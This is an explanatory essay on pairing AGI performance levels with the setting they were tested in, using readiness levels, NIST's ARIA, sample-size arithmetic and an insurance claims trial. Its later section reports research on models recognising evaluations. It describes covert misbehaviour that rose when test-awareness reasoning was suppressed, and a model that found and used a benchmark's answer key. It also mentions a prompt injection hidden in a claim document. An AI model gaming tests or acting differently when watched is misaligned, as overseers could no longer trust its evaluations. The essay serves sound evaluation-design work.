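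The claim therefore has evidence from an operational environment, which the AGI scales mostly lack, but no pass mark or independent record. It also covers a single organization. OpenAI's researchers know the agents unusually well, and few other employers could spend thousands of dollars a day on agents for one person. The word "researcher" also covers people who build infrastructure or manage projects. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output, and OpenAI says people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Under NASA's rule for proven parts in a new use, the same agents would start at a lower readiness level in a university laboratory until someone had tried them there.

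OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment research under human supervision by March 2028. It also wants companies to be required to publicly track how much AI is speeding up its own development. Those figures would still be hard to compare. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision, that the index weights tasks by human working time, and that some of the ratings come from Claude. Anthropic's estimate is not comparable with OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate on the tasks that researchers chose to delegate.

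Anthropic let METR, an outside organization, examine its progress. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. METR couldn't run a controlled experiment, so other causes remain possible. Progress on clearly defined tasks also may not carry over to research with vaguer goals. Readers can't fully check METR's judgment because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

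## Demonstration conditions an AGI level could carry

OpenAI had evidence from live work when it announced its research intern, but it had set no pass mark. "Levels of AGI", by Morris and colleagues, sets a pass mark for each task but doesn't specify where the task should be tested. The six cases compare as follows.

| Case | Does the grade depend on the test setting? | What counts as a pass | What happened when the setting, user or judge changed |
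|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's scale | Yes, from TRL 4 up | Performance that agrees with the engineers' predictions | A proven part in a new use drops to TRL 5, at least at first |
| US defense version | Yes, and tests must represent every intended use | The minimum functions the program requires | Tests with vehicle crews and pilots took an infantry display to TRL 6, but TRL 7 needs the infantry soldier's own environment |
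| Levels of AGI | No | A percentile of skilled adults on each task, with the share of tasks left open | DALL-E 2 was Expert with a skilled prompt writer and perhaps only Competent with an ordinary customer |
| Later AGI scales | Mostly no | Percentiles, points or thresholds | Unknown for the two most detailed protocols, which nobody has yet applied to a real system |
| Medical chatbots | No scale, but tests in several settings | Doctors' criteria, correct diagnoses, patients' health | Models alone identified the condition in 94.9% of scenarios, and people using them did so in fewer than 34.5% |
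| Software and research agents | No scale, but tests in several settings | Automated tests, a maintainer's approval, an employer's standard | Maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the patches that passed automated tests |

Readiness levels specify a test setting but don't compare the technology with people, while most AGI levels make that comparison without specifying a test setting. A grade that included both would need two parts, such as "Competent, shown in a relevant environment".

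A realistic setting doesn't always lower a score. In the Nairobi clinics, the AI tool's effect on treatment errors grew about threefold while engineers and staff adapted it to the work.

### A draft condition

The condition drafted here is this reference's own illustration. No company, standards body or research group has adopted it, and its numbers are open to argument. It applies to "Competent", the level at which a system does at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults. Morris and colleagues think that Competent AGI best matches many earlier ideas of AGI and that reaching it may bring rapid social change. They also suggest that a model's published documentation should list its mixture of performance levels, and the level and its condition could be printed there together.

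| Field | What the testers write down |
|---|---|
| Tested unit | The model version, instructions, tools, access rights and any human help, including anyone who picks the best of several answers |
| Operational environment | The real conditions of the work, described before any testing starts |
| Stressing features | How the test reproduces incomplete inputs, long duration, interruptions, other people and hostile users |
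| Coverage rule | The list of uses that the claim covers, and how the testers chose which ones to test |
| Human comparison | Who the skilled adults were, and how their setting matched the system's |
| Consistency | How often the unit succeeded on every repeat and every close variant of a task |
| Record of differences | Each way the test differed from real use, and whether that could have changed the result |

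The operational environment comes early for the same reason NASA makes engineers define the relevant environment at TRL 4, before they test in it.

An insurer's claims office has all five stressing features. A driver forgets to attach the police report. A disputed claim stays open for three weeks, and the handler has to remember what the garage said at the start. A burst pipe is reported while the handler is halfway through another task. The garage and the loss adjuster disagree, and someone has to ring both. Some claimants lie, and one may hide an instruction to the AI system in an attached document.

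Testers should add to the five conditions after each live trial. For example, a later test of a tool like Penda's should include the heavy use that slowed Penda's tool in the clinics.

### 780 comparisons for one job

Testers give the same claim to the AI system and to a handler drawn at random from all skilled claims handlers. A panel that doesn't know who made each decision picks the better one, and a tie counts as half a win. A system at the 50th percentile is better than half of the handlers, so it should win half of the comparisons.

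This conversion works at the median but not at higher percentiles, because luck on individual claims pulls every win rate toward 50%. If luck varies as much from claim to claim as skill varies from handler to handler, a system at the 90th percentile would win only about 77% of its comparisons. A tester who expected 90% would wrongly deny it the Expert grade.

Small samples settle very little. In 100 comparisons, a system with a true win rate of 55% could easily win 47 or 63. The standard formula for telling 55% from 50% is

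n = (1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 780.

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test, in which a system whose true win rate is 50% would appear to differ from 50% in one test out of 20. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning testers would detect a true win rate of 55% four times out of five. A stronger system needs fewer comparisons, about 194 if its true win rate is 60% and 47 if it is 70%.

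A system exactly at the median meets the definition of Competent but would nearly always fail this test, because it doesn't win more than half of its comparisons. Testers could instead accept proof that the win rate is above 45%, which also takes about 780 comparisons, but they would then sometimes pass a system slightly worse than the median handler. The choice between these two errors belongs in the definition of the level.

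The comparisons also have to be independent. Suppose testers recruit 78 handlers and give each ten claims. A very good handler will beat the system on most of the ten, so one handler's results are correlated. If that correlation is 0.2, the 780 comparisons carry about as much information as 280 independent ones.

A system could win 55% of comparisons because it writes clearer letters and still occasionally pay out on a crude fraud, so the testers also stage 300 attempts at fraud or manipulation and count the serious failures. If there are none, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate on such attempts is below about 1%, because a system that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of handling all 300 without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If there is one failure, they need about 475 attempts to establish the same bound. The bound applies only to the kinds of attempt the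 testers thought of. They should also try the same attempts on the human handlers, who may fail more than 1% of the time.

| | Laboratory | Relevant | Operational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested unit | The system with its instructions and tools | The same system, connected to a copy of the insurer's software | The same system, connected to the live software |
| Claims | Complete, tidy files from closed cases | Files with missing and contradictory documents, and actors as claimants | Whatever claimants send |
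| Duration | One claim at a time | Three weeks of simulated work, with urgent claims breaking in | At least three weeks of live work |
| Hostile users | None | 300 staged attempts | Real ones, as they come |
| Human comparison | 780 comparisons with handlers who read the same files | 780 with handlers who work in the same simulation | 780 with handlers who decide the same live claims separately |
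| Main entry in the record of differences | No missing documents, interruptions, colleagues or fraud | Staged claims, with nobody's money at stake | A clerk checks each decision before it goes out |
| Grade it supports | Competent at claims handling, shown in a laboratory environment | Competent at claims handling, shown in a relevant environment | Competent at claims handling, shown in an operational environment |

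In the live trial, the panel has to judge each decision as it stood before the clerk's check. Otherwise the trial would test the system and the clerk together, and a vigilant clerk's corrections could earn a poor system the grade. Some claims can't go to both sides, because only one side can make the first phone call to the claimant. The insurer would have to assign those claims at random, as Penda assigned its tool to clinicians.

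An office that settles 40 suitable claims a day would finish the live trial in about four weeks. But if one claim in 50 is fraudulent, the trial would include only about 16 frauds. Even if the system caught all of them, its true failure rate on fraud could be as high as 17%. The staged test gives a far tighter bound on rare events, so a system should have to pass the relevant-environment trial before the operational one, and its record should include both results.

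### The same answer every time

A system can win most comparisons and still be erratic. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The best five of the 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a model had to answer every variant correctly on every repeat, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

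The five models succeeded on every family when given four tries, so they had the ability but lacked consistency. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once in four tries and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points, and it was very large for weaker models. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

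These percentages don't measure how often models fail in ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of five models had already failed, and they asked single questions without tools to test the model alone. Their method applies to claims handling better than their numbers do. Testers could write four versions of each claim, changing the names, reordering the documents or adding an irrelevant detail, and run each version four times. The system would pass a claim only if all 16 decisions were acceptable. If errors were independent, a system that was right 97% of the time would pass only 61% of claims.

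Handlers would remember a claim they had already decided, so they could take its four versions weeks apart, mixed in with other work. The fair pass mark is the median handler's consistency over the same number of decisions, because people are inconsistent too. Morris and colleagues make the same allowance for generality, noting that individual people don't perform consistently across all possible tasks.

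A stricter mark may be justified. A human handler who misreads a form affects only their own claims, but an insurer that uses one AI system for every claim repeats the mistake across the whole company until somebody notices. A panel comparing single decisions would miss this difference.

### NIST's three kinds of test

ARIA, NIST's program for testing the risks of AI applications, is a partial precedent for the draft. NIST puts each application through model testing with a fixed set of prompts, red teaming by people who try to break its rules, and field testing by people who use it as they might in ordinary life. The pilot covered seven applications from five organizations (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). Each application did one or more of three tasks: describing a television series without spoilers, planning a meal, or planning a trip.

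NIST published example scores for three applications. A higher score means more risk, and the maximum is 10.

| Application and job | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, trip planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, television without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, since each did a different job. Scores for a single application also vary widely between kinds of test, though not always in the same direction. Application A looked almost free of risk on the fixed prompts but did worse with people. Application C did worst on the fixed prompts, perhaps because there were only eight and they concentrated on allergies, celiac disease and other dietary limits, while field testers planned whatever meal they liked. Each application's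 overall score is its worst result from the three kinds of test.

In readiness terms, model testing is a laboratory test. Red teaming adds hostile users and field testing adds untrained ones, which together make a relevant environment for a chatbot. Field testing isn't operational, because NIST asked testers to "suppose" that they wanted to plan a meal. NIST then asked how likely they would be to cook the meal but didn't require them to cook or eat it.

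Several of the draft's fields have no counterpart in ARIA. NIST scores applications for risk, not against skilled people, so its results can't give a percentile. ARIA also isn't a certification program, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. The article quotes NIST division chief Mark Przybocki as saying that "a single number to characterize the level of performance is often insufficient".

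Since the pilot, the program has moved toward guidance for others. NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations on September 18, 2026. A separate draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), was open for comment until October 6 and describes a four-stage method for organizations to build assessments around their own goals. For laboratory tests, NIST announced an AI Technology Evaluation in July that will grade models on exclusive data in selected areas, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). So the US government now has programs that cover two of the draft's three settings, but neither issues a level.

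### From one job to general ability

All the numbers so far concern one job, but a claim of AGI concerns most cognitive work. A general system has no single operational environment to describe. Both of the defense department's methods for establishing coverage also seem unworkable, since nobody can test every use and there is no accepted theory for predicting performance in tutoring from results in claims handling.

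*Revisiting Technology Readiness Levels for relevant Artificial Intelligence technologies*, a report for the EU's Joint Research Centre (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022), argues that assessors have to assign readiness separately for each level of generality.

A third route is random sampling. Suppose the company claiming AGI first publishes a list of several hundred kinds of work its claim covers. After the company fixes the tested unit, an outside body draws 29 kinds at random and runs the trial on each. If the system passes all 29, the testers can be 95% confident that it would pass on at least 90% of the list, because a system that passed on only 90% would pass all 29 less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). Allowing one failure would raise the number of draws to 46. The 90% figure is an example from Morris and colleagues.

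Under these rules, a system with a true win rate of 55% on every kind of work has an 80% chance of passing each trial of 780 comparisons, so it would pass all 29 less than once in 600 attempts. A system with a true win rate of 60% would pass all 29 more than 99% of the time. "Competent" would therefore mean clearly better than the median handler, tutor and bookkeeper. Testers who wanted it to mean level with them could use larger samples or the 45% margin.

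They could also pool the comparisons from all kinds of work and require one average win rate. That would take much less testing, but it has the same defect as a percentage-of-AGI score, because a system could make up for very poor tutoring with excellent bookkeeping.

Sampling can show what share of the list a system can do, but not whether it can do a particular job. A school that wants to know whether the system can tutor its pupils learns little from success at 29 other things, and should run its own trial. Whoever writes the list also has a lot of influence over the grade. A list taken from a national classification of occupations would leave out unpaid things that people value, such as comforting a friend, although Morris and colleagues want tasks with social and artistic value to count. A company could also shorten the list until its system passed, as a weapons program can narrow the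 intended uses of its equipment. Any report of the grade therefore has to name the list.

Supervised trials in 29 real workplaces would take years, so the realistic outcome is a mixed grade, such as "Competent AGI, shown in a relevant environment for 29 kinds of work, and in an operational environment for claims handling and software maintenance". This is clumsy, but engineers already use roughly this kind of description for a technology that has flown on one kind of mission and not on others.

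The testing methods are also new. The government institutes in NAAIMES were still raising open questions about testing AI agents when they met in Seoul in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### When the system recognizes the test

Unlike an engine in a wave tank, an AI model may perform differently in a test than in real use, and a simulated claims office is the kind of setting a model might recognize as staged.

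Models are good at recognizing tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked which were tests. Given one record of each kind, a model would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%. Within each family of closed models, the newest did best.

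Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognize a test, but not whether they then behave differently, and the evidence on behavior is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behavior. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) because the model seemed to have recognized the evaluation.

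Other experiments did find an effect. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model misbehaved covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested. It also describes a Claude model that worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it, so a grade from that run would not have measured the model's competence.

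Vishwarupe and colleagues define the *evaluation differential* as the average score under test-like conditions minus the average score under conditions like real use. They prove that it can't be determined from an overall average. A model that always succeeds in tests and always fails in use averages 50% over an equal mix of the two, and so does a model that succeeds half the time in both. Repeating the same test therefore doesn't help, and testers need to measure performance separately in each setting.

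The draft provides for this when a system has been through both a relevant and an operational trial. Suppose it wins 58% of comparisons in the simulated claims office and 51% on live claims. The differential is seven points, and with about 790 comparisons in each setting, the testers would have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. They couldn't tell how much of the gap came from recognition and how much from, say, worse handwriting on the live forms, but an insurer deciding whether to rely on the simulation doesn't need that breakdown.

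If there has been no live trial, the record of differences can at least include how easily models tell records of the simulated office from records of a real one. Testers can measure this with the method of Li and colleagues. The real records should come from the same family of models as the judging model, because Li and colleagues found that the style of the model that produced a record affects whether it looks like a test.

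Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that some tasks exist only as tests, so there is no ordinary use to compare them with. They suggest restricting the claim. Test results can still support a finding that a model can do something under the observed conditions, but they may not support a claim about how often it will do so in use. "Competent, shown in a relevant environment" is already restricted in this way. The restriction matters more for safety behavior, because a model that hides bad conduct in tests could pass every staged trial, and a competence grade shouldn't count as evidence that a system is safe.

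### When the model changes

Companies replace models every few months. A strict assessor would say that each update voids the grade because the tested unit no longer exists. The medical chatbot in the Boston study was updated halfway through its trial, so under this rule it would have lost its grade.

NASA's rule for proven parts in a new use suggests a compromise. Under the draft, every grade would include a model version and a date. After an update, a system would have to repeat the laboratory test to hold the laboratory grade, and the simulated trial to regain the relevant grade.

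The second trial is much cheaper than the first. The simulated office and staged frauds already exist, and the handlers' decisions are on file, so the testers only need to run the new system and have the panel judge its decisions against the old human ones. Live claims can't be reused this way, because the testers can't replay them with a claimant who responds to the new system. The saving shrinks with each reuse, since testers would have to replace some of the staged claims and handlers. The claims may leak into training data, and the handlers on file will gradually stop representing the trade, especially as real handlers start to use AI tools.

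Voiding a grade at every change would also give companies a reason to delay repairs. An insurer might put off fixing a security flaw to keep its certificate. So for small changes, the testers could run only the 300 staged attempts and 194 comparisons. If the system's true win rate is still 60%, this smaller trial will confirm four times out of five that it remains above half. The testers would have to judge which changes are small. A one-line edit to a system's instructions can change its behavior a great deal, so a quick sample of its outputs before and after the change would be a safer guide than the length of the edit.

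None of this works unless the insurer knows when the model changes, so its contract should require the supplier to keep the same version or give notice of any change.

### Cost, delay and harm

A full trial in a relevant environment would need 22,620 human comparisons, 780 for each of the 29 kinds of work. If each takes a skilled adult half an hour, that is about 11,300 hours, or roughly $680,000 at $60 an hour. Panels would add to this, and building 29 convincing simulated workplaces would probably cost far more than the people's time. A company that trains leading models could pay for the trial, but a university group probably couldn't. If only such companies can afford the trials, they will end up grading themselves unless an outside body runs the test at their expense.

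Delay is a more serious objection for safety planners, but pairing a level with its test environment helps, since a company can publish "Competent, shown in a laboratory environment" as soon as it has the laboratory result. The pair is also compatible with Principle 4 of the Levels of AGI, because if a regulator forbids a live trial, the system keeps its performance grade and its relevant-environment label and lacks only the operational label.

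Some abilities are too dangerous to test live, so NIST uses harmless stand-ins in ARIA. The television job stands in for jobs that involve private, proprietary or dangerous information, and red teamers try to make the application give away a plot twist. This makes the test safe and easy to repeat. But a system might guard the end of a television series carelessly because a leak would do no harm, and guard a password well, or the other way round. The record of differences therefore has to include the stand-in.
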